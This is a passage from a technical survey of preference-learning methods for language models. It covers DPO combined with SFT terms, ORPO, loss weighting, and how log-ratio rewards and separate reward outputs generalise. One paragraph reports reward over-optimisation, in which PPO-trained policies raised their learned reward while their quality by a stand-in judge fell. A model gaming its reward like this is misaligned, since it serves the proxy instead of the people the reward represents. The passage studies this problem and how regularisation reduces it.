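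Their motivating example has three responses with true rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0, and one comparison, in which the first beats the second. Driving the second response's probability to zero minimises the DPO loss however the rest is divided, so a policy that gives the worst response half the probability also minimises it. The SFT term rules that policy out. With independent logits, DPO wouldn't reach it anyway, because training would raise the first response's logit and leave the third's unchanged. The danger arises when responses share parameters, as in the experiments by Razin and colleagues.

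Liu and colleagues tested the loss on two 7-billion-parameter models, with $\eta = 0.005$. The preferred responses kept a notably higher log-probability than under DPO. With GPT-4 as the judge, the models trained with this loss beat the DPO models in 56% and 54% of comparisons, but each figure comes from only 150 examples and has a standard error of about 4 points. The length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 21.2 to 23.3 for one model and from 15.4 to 15.5 for the other.

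### A large gain on reasoning

The clearest evidence for the SFT term comes from mathematics. In *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) had Llama-2-70B-Chat write up to 30 solutions to each training problem. They paired solutions that reached the right answer with solutions that didn't, trained the model on the pairs using DPO plus an SFT term on the correct solutions, and then repeated the process with the new model.

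| Accuracy (%) | GSM8K | ARC-Challenge | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 55.6 | 77.8 | 12.5 |
| SFT on correct solutions | 65.2 | 79.8 | 16.8 |
| DPO | 61.8 | 82.8 | 12.4 |
| SFT on correct solutions, then DPO | 60.3 | 83.5 | 10.5 |
| DPO with SFT term, first round | 73.1 | 84.8 | 17.7 |
| DPO with SFT term, last round | 81.6 | 86.7 | 20.8 |

Only the first five rows allow a fair comparison, because later rounds add new data. On GSM8K, the joint loss beat DPO by 11 points and SFT by 8. Running SFT first and DPO second didn't help, so the SFT term has to be included during preference training. Starting the joint loss from the SFT model gave the same score, 73.1. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, the joint loss beat SFT followed by DPO by only 1.3 points, and on MATH, a set of competition problems, it beat SFT alone by only 0.9. Both gaps are within ordinary sampling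 error.

The log-probabilities help explain the GSM8K result. Under DPO alone, correct solutions became less likely during training, most clearly when the run began from the SFT model. They became more likely when the SFT term was added. SFT alone raised the log-probabilities of incorrect solutions almost as much as those of correct ones, as happened to "Never" in the caricature.

Token weights may explain why adding the SFT term helps so much in mathematics. A wrong solution often contains many correct steps. DPO lowers the probability of those steps in the wrong solution and raises it where the same steps appear in a right one. To the extent that these effects cancel, the SFT term makes the steps more likely overall.

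Pang and colleagues point out that their model wrote both solutions in nearly every pair, so both were reasonably likely from the start. They leave open whether the SFT term is necessary when the responses come from other models.

### ORPO: no reference model

Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024) start from SFT in *ORPO* and add a comparison as a mild correction. They had noticed the same side effect when they fine-tuned a 350-million-parameter model on preferred replies only. The rejected replies also became more likely, sometimes more likely than the preferred ones.

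Let $P(y \mid x)$ be the geometric mean of a response's token probabilities, so that length doesn't matter, and let its odds be $P/(1-P)$. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ORPO}} = -\log P(y_w \mid x) - \lambda \log \sigma\!\left( \log \frac{\text{odds}(y_w)}{\text{odds}(y_l)} \right).$$

*RainbowPO* (2024) writes the SFT term in this length-averaged form as well. The weight on each token's log-probability is then

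$$\frac{1}{T_w}\left(1 + \frac{\lambda \delta}{1 - P_w}\right) \text{ (preferred)}, \qquad -\frac{1}{T_l} \cdot \frac{\lambda \delta}{1 - P_l} \text{ (rejected)},$$

where $\delta$ is one half if the odds are equal and approaches zero as the preferred response pulls ahead. With $\lambda = 0.1$ and both $P$ equal to 0.5, a preferred token gets $1.1/T_w$ and a rejected one $-0.1/T_l$. Hong and colleagues say that the factor $1/(1-P)$ amplifies the gradient when $P$ is low, but it does the opposite: it is 1.1 at $P = 0.1$ and 10 at $P = 0.9$.

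Leaving out the reference model saves memory and a training stage, but it also changes what a token's credit measures. ORPO's score uses the token's probability instead of its log-ratio, so a common word raises a response's score just because it is predictable. The comparison's effects on the tokens of a shared opening also no longer cancel. If the preferred response has 200 tokens and the rejected one has 100, then with the example's settings the comparison gives each opening token a weight of $-0.0005$, while SFT gives it $+0.005$.

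ORPO did well in its first tests, but the baselines varied in quality. Phi-2, a model with 2.7 billion parameters, won 71.8% of comparisons on the original AlpacaEval after ORPO and 50.6% after SFT and DPO. For Llama-2-7B, the SFT and DPO baseline produced text that Hong and colleagues couldn't evaluate, which suggests that the training run failed. The closest match is between two versions of Mistral-7B on AlpacaEval 2. The ORPO version scored 11.3 and the public Zephyr model, trained with SFT and then DPO, scored 11.0, each with a standard error of about one point.

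### Two losses on different scales

The balance between the SFT and comparison losses varies widely across published settings. For responses of 200 tokens, the table shows the SFT weight on a preferred token divided by the comparison's weight on it at the start of training.

| | Settings | SFT weight ÷ comparison weight |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | $w = 0.005\beta$, summed | 0.01 |
| Pang and colleagues | $w = 1$, averaged over tokens, $\beta = 0.1$ | 0.1 |
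| ORPO on Mistral | $\lambda = 0.1$, averaged, $P = 0.5$ | 10 |
| *The Hitchhiker's Guide*, as written | $w = 1$, summed, $\beta = 0.1$ | 20 |

The second and fourth rows are meant to describe the same method, but the guide's formula leaves out the division by response length, which changes the balance by a factor of 200. A reported weight is hard to interpret without knowing whether the SFT term is a sum or an average. In the first row, the SFT term has a hundredth of the comparison's weight, which seems too weak to keep the probability of the preferred responses up as visibly as Liu and colleagues report. The term may take effect late in training, since the two weights are equal once the margin reaches about 5.3, or the code may scale it differently.

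Averaging the SFT loss over tokens also shifts credit between responses. With Pang and colleagues' settings, each token of a 20-token answer gets an SFT weight of 0.05, and each token of a 400-token answer gets 0.0025, while DPO weights tokens in both answers equally. DPO therefore provides most of the training signal for the long answer, while the two losses contribute equally for the short one. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) weights SFT examples in proportion to their length to keep short examples from having an outsized influence on the gradient.

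Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, object to equal token weights in the comparison loss because an early mistake can spoil everything after it. They cut the longer response in each pair to the length of the shorter one. For DPO on a base version of Llama-3-8B, this raised the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 16.9 to 28.4. On an instruction-tuned Llama-3-8B, the same measure rose from 65.9 to 70.4, but the Arena-Hard score fell from 36.3 to 29.1. In a joint loss, the comparison would no longer train the tokens cut from a longer preferred response, but SFT could still train the whole response.

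A second mismatch concerns $\beta$. Suppose two responses are equally likely under the reference, and six out of seven demonstrators and six out of seven annotators choose the first. With $\beta = 1$, both terms are minimized when the policy produces the first response six times as often as the second. With $\beta = 0.1$, the SFT term is still minimized at a ratio of 6, but the comparison term is minimized at $6^{10}$, about 60 million. Minimizing the combined loss gives the first response a probability of 0.89 for $w = 1$ and 0.999998 for $w = 0.05$, so $w$ determines how strongly the policy favors it even though the two groups agree perfectly.

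The cause is that one $\beta$ describes two kinds of human behaviour. If demonstrators follow the same reward with a scale $\beta_D$ of their own, the rule of choice implies

$$p_{\text{dem}}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) \left( \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \right)^{\beta/\beta_D}.$$

Plain SFT assumes that $\beta_D = \beta$. In the example, setting $\beta_D = 1$ instead converts the policy's ratio of 60 million back to the demonstrators' ratio of 6, which removes the conflict. But turning these values into probabilities requires a sum over all responses, which the direct loss was meant to avoid.

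Self-Play AIHF, from Li and colleagues, partly avoids this by replacing the SFT term with a second DPO-style comparison, in which the demonstration beats a response sampled from the policy. Both terms then shrink as their margins grow. However, the demonstration is no longer a sample from the policy's own distribution, and training again needs fresh responses.

The reference model affects only the comparison gradient, because the SFT gradient doesn't contain it. If the reference in the two-response example already favours the first response by four to one, the comparison term with $\beta = 1$ has a target ratio of 24, while the demonstrations' target ratio is still 6. Using a reference already trained by SFT on the same demonstrations builds in this conflict, which is the double counting already seen in AIHF. Pang and colleagues replace the reference each round with the previous round's model,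 so every margin returns to zero at the start of a round and the comparison term regains its full weight.

### When the demonstrations are worse

So far the demonstrators and annotators have agreed. Now suppose 70% of demonstrators write a vague answer and 30% a precise one, while 90% of annotators prefer the precise one. With $\beta = 0.1$ and a neutral reference, the joint loss gives the precise answer a probability of 0.95 when the SFT weight is $w = 0.05$, but only 0.34 when $w = 1$. Such disagreement is a risk when the demonstrations come from hurried writers and the preferred responses from a stronger model. More training doesn't help, because the SFT term keeps pulling the policy towards what the demonstrators wrote.

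Using the preferred responses as demonstrations avoids that conflict, but a response can win a comparison and still be poor. Most ARC-Challenge questions have four options, so a guess is right about a quarter of the time, and some of the winning solutions reach the right letter through faulty reasoning. If the same faulty step is as common in the losing solutions, the comparisons give it no net credit, but the SFT term still gives it the same weight as every sound step. Accuracy on ARC-Challenge still rose, but it is based only on the final letter, so we can't tell from it whether the reasoning also improved.

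## Which kind of reward judges new responses better?

A reward learned from human data has to score responses that nobody has compared. Two choices, often confused, affect how well it does this: whether the reward is assigned to the whole response or to each token, and whether the network computes it with a separate output or from the policy's log-ratios. The usual explicit reward model has a separate output for the whole response, while log-ratio rewards add up over tokens, so comparing these two models changes both choices at once. But a separate output can also score every token, which makes it possible to measure the effect of each choice separately.

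Both ways of computing a reward can express the same preferences, as the log-ratio identity showed, but with finite training data they can still produce different rewards.

### The same comparisons, two rewards

In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained both kinds of reward on the same comparisons with the same Bradley-Terry loss, starting from six instruction-tuned models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. For the separate output, they used a linear layer on the hidden state at the end of the response. They measured accuracy on unseen pairs, where guessing gives 50%.

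Razin and colleagues trained one set of rewards on UltraFeedback and tested it on held-out pairs, on the same pairs after GPT-4.1 had paraphrased the responses or translated them into French or Spanish, and on pairs from mathematics and code. They trained another set on RewardMATH, a mathematics dataset, and used the mathematics pairs in RewardBench to test a change of wording and chat and code to test a change of subject.

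| Accuracy (%) | Separate output | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|
| *Trained on UltraFeedback* | | |
| Held-out pairs | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| Paraphrased or translated | 66.5 | 60.2 |
| Mathematics and code | 62.1 | 72.0 |
| *Trained on RewardMATH* | | |
| Held-out pairs | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| Other mathematics pairs | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| Chat and code | 50.5 | 51.7 |

Razin and colleagues conclude that log-ratio rewards depend more on superficial features of the wording. The lower half of the table strongly supports this, since the log-ratio reward fell from near-perfect accuracy to chance on other mathematics pairs. But those pairs come from a different collection, so more than the wording may have changed. The chat results are less clear. When the responses were reworded, the separate output lost 8.7 points and the log-ratio reward lost only 4.4. The log-ratio reward was worse both before and after the rewording,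 but it was not more sensitive to it. Razin and colleagues reply in effect that held-out chat pairs already test a change of wording, because they resemble the training pairs in meaning but differ in their exact words.

After training on chat, the log-ratio reward scored ten points higher than the other reward on mathematics and code, but about ten points lower on held-out chat. Razin and colleagues leave the reason to future work. After training on mathematics, neither reward could judge chat or code.

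In all six tests, the separate outputs also produced wider margins between responses, relative to the spread of their rewards. This matters because reinforcement learning progresses slowly when the reward hardly varies between the policy's responses.

Benchmarks of finished models favour separate outputs too, but they don't hold the training data fixed. In *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of diverse preferences, the log-ratio reward of an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model trained with DPO averaged 55.4%. Four explicit reward models of similar size scored between 61.9% and 70.0%. In *AgentRM* (2025), which compares rewards for agents that carry out tasks over many steps, a separate output did better than both a log-ratio reward and a language model acting as judge.

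### Why the exact words matter

Razin and colleagues trace the difference to what one training step on a comparison does to the reward of some other response. They hold the hidden states fixed and train only the last layer. For a separate output, a step of size $\eta$ changes the reward of a response $\bar y$ to a prompt $\bar x$ by

$$\eta\,\sigma(-m)\,\big\langle h_{\bar x,\bar y},\; h_{x,y_w} - h_{x,y_l} \big\rangle,$$

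where $h$ is the hidden state at the end of a response and $m$ is the current margin. The reward rises if the new response has a hidden state more like that of the winner than that of the loser. The words matter only through the hidden states, which tend to be similar for responses with similar meanings.

A log-ratio reward has one contribution for every pair of positions, one in the new response and one in a training response. Each contribution multiplies the similarity of the two hidden states by a coefficient that depends on the tokens. If the new response has token $a$ in state $\bar s$ and the training response has token $v$ in state $s$, the coefficient is

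$$\rho = \mathbf{1}[a = v] - \pi(a \mid s) - \pi(v \mid \bar s) + \sum_b \pi(b \mid \bar s)\,\pi(b \mid s).$$

The coefficient is the dot product of two vectors that SFT already used. Each vector is 1 at the chosen token and 0 elsewhere, minus the model's probabilities. The coefficient is positive when the two tokens are the same. It tends to be negative when they differ but each would have been a likely choice in the other's place, as with two synonyms.

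Suppose a prompt asks whether the model agrees with a statement, and the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.5, "Sure" 0.2, "No" 0.2 and "Nope" 0.1. An annotator prefers "Yes" to "No". For the separate output, assume the hidden state after each answer is a single number for agreement, which is 1 for "Yes", 0.9 for "Sure", −1 for "No" and −0.9 for "Nope". If we leave out the step size and other common factors, the rewards change as follows.

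| | Yes | Sure | No | Nope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate output | +2.0 | +1.8 | −2.0 | −1.8 |
| Log-ratio | +0.7 | −0.3 | −1.3 | −0.3 |

The separate output now scores "Sure" above "Nope", although neither occurred in the comparison. The log-ratio reward for both has fallen by the same amount. Razin and colleagues prove the general case for one-token responses and fixed hidden states. On pairs of tokens that never occurred in training, the accuracy of the log-ratio reward stays at exactly 50% however long training lasts. The separate output eventually ranks correctly every pair that a maximum-margin classifier fitted to the training hidden states would rank correctly.

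The theorem describes an extreme case, because its proof relies heavily on the hidden states being fixed. If training could also change the hidden state before the answer, it would move that state towards the output vector of "Yes" and away from that of "No". "Sure" would then gain on "Nope" to the extent that output vectors reflect meaning.

The log-ratio reward did even worse in an experiment where every parameter could change. Razin and colleagues took prompts about whether a model agrees with a statement, and wrote four phrases of agreement as preferred responses and four of disagreement as rejected ones. Both rewards ranked these phrases perfectly, including on new prompts. On paraphrases, the separate output was still right every time, but the log-ratio reward was right only about 2% of the time, when the theorem would suggest 50%. A reward that is wrong this consistently has learned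 a cue that favors the rejected responses among the new phrases. With only four phrases on each side, a few shared words might explain this.

Razin and colleagues trained separate outputs on the hidden states of all the tokens in a response instead of only the last, and trained log-ratio rewards without a reference model. Neither change explained the gap between the two kinds of reward. They also tested a third kind, the probability that the model answers "Yes" when asked whether a response is good. This reward is a token probability, but it behaved like a separate output because the "Yes" token is a judgment of the response, not part of it. On this evidence, how the network computes the reward matters more than whether it scores tokens or whole responses.

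### Is judging easier than writing?

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) explain the advantage of a separate reward differently in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*. They start from the result that fitting a reward and then optimising a policy for it gives the same policy as fitting the policy directly to the comparisons, if the reward network can represent exactly the rewards that policies' log-probabilities can represent and every step finds its optimum. The reward model also can't add information, because it learns from the same comparisons.

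Training a separate reward model still helped in practice. Swamy and colleagues used Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts. Their reward model started from the same SFT checkpoint as the policy, with one added linear layer, and learned from the same comparisons. The policy then wrote 25 summaries per prompt, and DPO trained it on the ones the reward model ranked highest and lowest. This gave a win rate 10 to 12 points higher than DPO on the original comparisons, and the gap stayed about the same with smaller fractions of the data. Nearly tripling the number of prompts for new summaries hardly helped, which is evidence against the idea that more samples make optimisation easier.

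On held-out comparisons, rewards from separate outputs were the most accurate, followed by sums of log-probabilities without a reference model, and then log-ratio rewards. The order was the same when each reward was used to pick the best of many summaries.

Their explanation is that judging can be easier to learn than writing. In their maze example, recognising a good route only requires checking that it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, which a modest number of routes can teach. Finding a route requires knowing the best direction in every cell. Learning a log-ratio reward is like learning to find a route, because the log-ratio of a token includes the soft value of everything that could follow. Turning a soft Q-function into a policy takes only an exponential and a normalisation, whereas turning a reward into a policy means solving a reinforcement learning problem. If training tends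 to find simple functions first, a separate output will learn a simple reward, and reinforcement learning then has to consider only the policies that are optimal for simple rewards.

Three results fit this account. A reward model much smaller than the policy picked summaries about as well as one the same size as the policy. The benefit of the separate reward shrank to about one point when summaries were two words long and took almost no planning to write. The benefit disappeared when the reward was ROUGE-L, which measures the overlap of words, in order, with a human summary. Computing ROUGE-L requires knowing the human summary, and anyone who knows it can give it as the response.

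Razin and colleagues object that a log-ratio reward can rank answers correctly even if its policy is very unlikely to generate the correct ones. For example, we can construct a policy by multiplying the reference probability of every correct response to a task by $e^{\delta/\beta}$ and then normalising. Each correct response then has a log-ratio reward exactly $\delta$ higher than each incorrect one, so the reward ranks them correctly. But the total probability of a correct response grows by a factor of at most $e^{\delta/\beta}$. With $\delta = \beta$, a probability of one in a billion rises to less than three in a billion.

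They tested this on Hamiltonian cycles, routes through a network of points that visit each point once and return to the start. Checking such a route is easy, but no one knows a fast general method for finding one. They trained Pythia-1B on comparisons between valid and invalid routes. On new networks, the log-ratio reward was right 99.3% of the time and the separate output 98.0%. The policy behind the log-ratio reward generated no valid routes.

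This refutes the claim that a log-ratio reward must learn to write responses in order to judge them. It is weaker evidence about summaries, because their faults are often less local than those in the experiment. Every response in the experiment listed all the points in some order, so a route was invalid only if two consecutive points were not connected. A next-token model can detect that at a single position by lowering the probability of unconnected points, without planning the rest of the route.

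The disagreement is also narrow. Razin and colleagues allow that the difficulty of writing may explain why DPO policies do worse than policies trained with a reward model, and deny only that it explains the difference in accuracy between the rewards. Their own explanation accounts for the ROUGE-L result equally well, since ROUGE-L counts exact words and log-ratio rewards depend on them. It fits the two-word summaries less easily, because their theorem predicts that log-ratio rewards are at the greatest disadvantage on very short responses. But that test measured the quality of the policies rather than the accuracy of the rewards, and GPT-4o supplied both the preferences and the final judgements.

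Both accounts support using a separate reward in a joint objective. Training one policy on the sum of an SFT loss and a DPO loss means that the same token probabilities are used to judge responses and to write them. AIHF keeps a separate reward, which could generalise better because it is simpler, on one account, or because it depends less on wording, on the other.

### Two outputs on one network

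*HAF-RM* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2024) also gives one network both outputs. It keeps the layer that predicts tokens and adds a reward layer to the same hidden states. The reward layer is trained with the Bradley-Terry loss and the token layer with DPO, on the same comparisons. Only the reward layer scores new responses. The table shows average accuracy on held-out pairs from five datasets.

| Accuracy (%) | Reward loss only | DPO only | Both |
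|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 69.5 | 68.6 | 74.1 |
| Mistral-7B base | 67.1 | 69.8 | 71.8 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 73.2 | 75.9 | 76.5 |

Log-ratio rewards had the higher average on two of the three models here, contrary to the UltraFeedback result. Much of their advantage came from BeaverTails, a safety dataset on which DPO scored between 88% and 93% and the reward loss alone scored between 76% and 81%. Being sensitive to exact words helps on such a dataset if harmless and harmful replies use distinctive vocabulary.

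It didn't carry over to other data. Liu and colleagues trained on one dataset at a time and tested on related parts of RewardBench. The log-ratio rewards averaged 42% to 53% accuracy, while the reward layer trained with both losses averaged 78% to 82%. Several log-ratio results were far below 50%, although Liu and colleagues describe them as close to it. After training on helpfulness comparisons, the three models were right only 14% to 19% of the time. This is the same consistent error as on the paraphrased phrases of agreement. Length could be one cause, because a total over tokens tends to grow in size with the number of tokens.

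Adding DPO to the reward loss raised these RewardBench averages by 6.8 and 7.8 points for the two Mistral models and by 1.7 for Phi-2. (The paper gives 8.35 for Phi-2, which is the sum of the five gains instead of their mean.) The combined model was also better, though still not good, at picking the best of several responses. Out of four Phi-2 responses, it chose GPT-4-turbo's favourite 34% of the time, compared with 27% for the reward loss alone, 23% for DPO alone and 25% for random choice.

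Liu and colleagues credit the improvement to token-level supervision. But DPO weights all tokens equally, so the added loss contains no information about which tokens were good. It does act directly on the hidden state before every token, while the reward loss acts on the hidden state at the end of the response.

Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, use the same architecture for another reason. A new reward layer starts with random weights, and training it can distort hidden states that the network learned from a much wider range of text. A text-generation loss on the original output layer helps to preserve those states. For this loss, they tried both DPO and an SFT loss on the preferred responses, using a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model.

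| Accuracy (%) | Held-out pairs | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| *400,000 training pairs* | | | |
| Reward loss only | 72.1 | 73.4 | 71.2 |
| With DPO | 73.8 | 79.2 | 73.4 |
| With SFT | 73.2 | 79.8 | 73.4 |
| *40,000 training pairs* | | | |
| Reward loss only | 68.8 | 70.3 | 69.1 |
| With DPO | 70.2 | 71.6 | 71.3 |
| With SFT | 71.5 | 78.7 | 73.0 |

The last two columns are human judgements on prompts and responses unlike the training data, and the gains are generally larger there. With few comparisons, the SFT term helped more than the DPO term. On RewardBench, a Mistral-7B reward model trained on 40,000 pairs improved from 68.2% to 78.3% with the SFT term and a linear reward layer. The reward loss alone reached 76.3% with ten times the data. But one Gemma version with a DPO term fell from 64.5% to 61.7%.

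The SFT term also made the reward harder to exploit. Yang and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter reward model, trained on the entire comparison dataset, as a stand-in for human judgement. They trained other reward models on 20,000 pairs labelled by the stand-in, then used each to pick the best of up to 405 responses. With Mistral-7B, responses chosen by the regularised reward scored 1.5 on the stand-in, against 0.5 for the ordinary one. When policies were trained with PPO on the ordinary rewards, their scores on the stand-in began to fall early in training while the rewards themselves kept rising. The regularised reward largely avoided this, even when the labels of a quarter of the pairs were swapped.

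This is already a joint objective of a kind, with a comparison loss on an explicit reward and an SFT loss on the network beneath it. In AIHF, demonstrations train the reward itself, whereas here the SFT loss only shapes the hidden states that the reward layer takes as input. Yang and colleagues derive their loss from an objective in which the policy is optimal for the reward, but then drop that requirement, so the policy and the reward layer can imply different rewards. In *GRAM*, Wang, Gan and colleagues (2025) take learning from text without preference labels further by training a generative reward model on unlabelled data before fine-tuning it on labelled preferences.

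### A reward read from the logits

*Generalist Reward Models* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) scores responses with the logits of an instruction-tuned model, using no comparisons and no added output. It argues that any model trained to predict the next token already contains a general-purpose reward. Like *Beyond Imitation*, it connects next-token training with inverse reinforcement learning and recovers the reward by treating the logits as a soft Q-function.

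*LC-ERD* (2026) gives a version of this proof and concludes that the logits and the Q-function are identical. They match only up to the free constant in each state, so the token rewards are partly arbitrary. The total reward for a response is less arbitrary. If the value after the last token is zero, it equals $V(x) + \log \pi(y \mid x)$, so it ranks responses to a prompt by their log-probability and favours short, predictable ones. In the example, it would rank "Yes" above "Sure" and put "Sure" level with "No". The near-zero correlations that Wulfmeier and colleagues found for plain SFT came from rewards of this kind, though the arbitrary constants may partly explain them.

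A reward of this kind could still be useful where good answers are also the most probable ones. But it is trained only on demonstrations and other text, so it can't show whether training on comparisons would correct its bias toward familiar wording.

### What demonstrations would do to each reward

Suppose a demonstrator answers "Yes" in the same example, and the model takes one training step on that demonstration. With the log-ratio reward, SFT changes the scores of "Yes", "Sure", "No" and "Nope" by +0.34, −0.36, −0.36 and −0.26. "Sure" is also correct, but its score falls as much as that of "No" and more than that of "Nope". When the reward is a separate output, AIHF's gradient depends on the difference between the demonstration's hidden state, 1, and the average over the policy's own answers, 0.39. The scores then change by +0.61, +0.55, −0.61 and −0.55, so "Sure" gains almost as much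 as "Yes".

The policy's own samples matter only when the reward is separate from the policy. Swamy and colleagues prove that, under a linear loss, contrasting demonstrations with these samples gives a log-ratio reward the same expected update as SFT, because the gradient of $\log \pi$ averages to zero over the policy's own responses. The gradient of a separate reward need not average to zero, so that reward can learn from the samples which features demonstrators avoid.

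All this assumes that the hidden states represent agreement or quality more prominently than authorship. Otherwise the separate output will reward everything written in the demonstrators' style, and demonstrations could make its scores less accurate. Comparisons between two of the policy's own responses don't have this problem, because both responses have the same author.

None of these studies trains both kinds of reward on the same demonstrations and comparisons and then tests how well each judges new responses. Razin et al. use only comparisons. Liu et al. and Yang et al. add a policy loss, but on responses from the same comparisons. Zeng et al. test a demonstration-trained reward model with a separate output on RewardBench, but they don't compare it with a log-ratio reward trained on the same data. The tests of AIHF and Direct AIHF compare the policies the two methods produce rather than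 their rewards.

A fair test would start both rewards from the same SFT checkpoint, use demonstrations from a separate source, and include versions trained only on demonstrations or only on comparisons. It would cover both reworded responses, where separate outputs have done better, and new subjects, where log-ratio rewards have sometimes done better. A simpler first attempt could use a network with two outputs, since one training run provides a score from the reward layer and another from the token probabilities. Liu and colleagues leave combining the two scores to future work.
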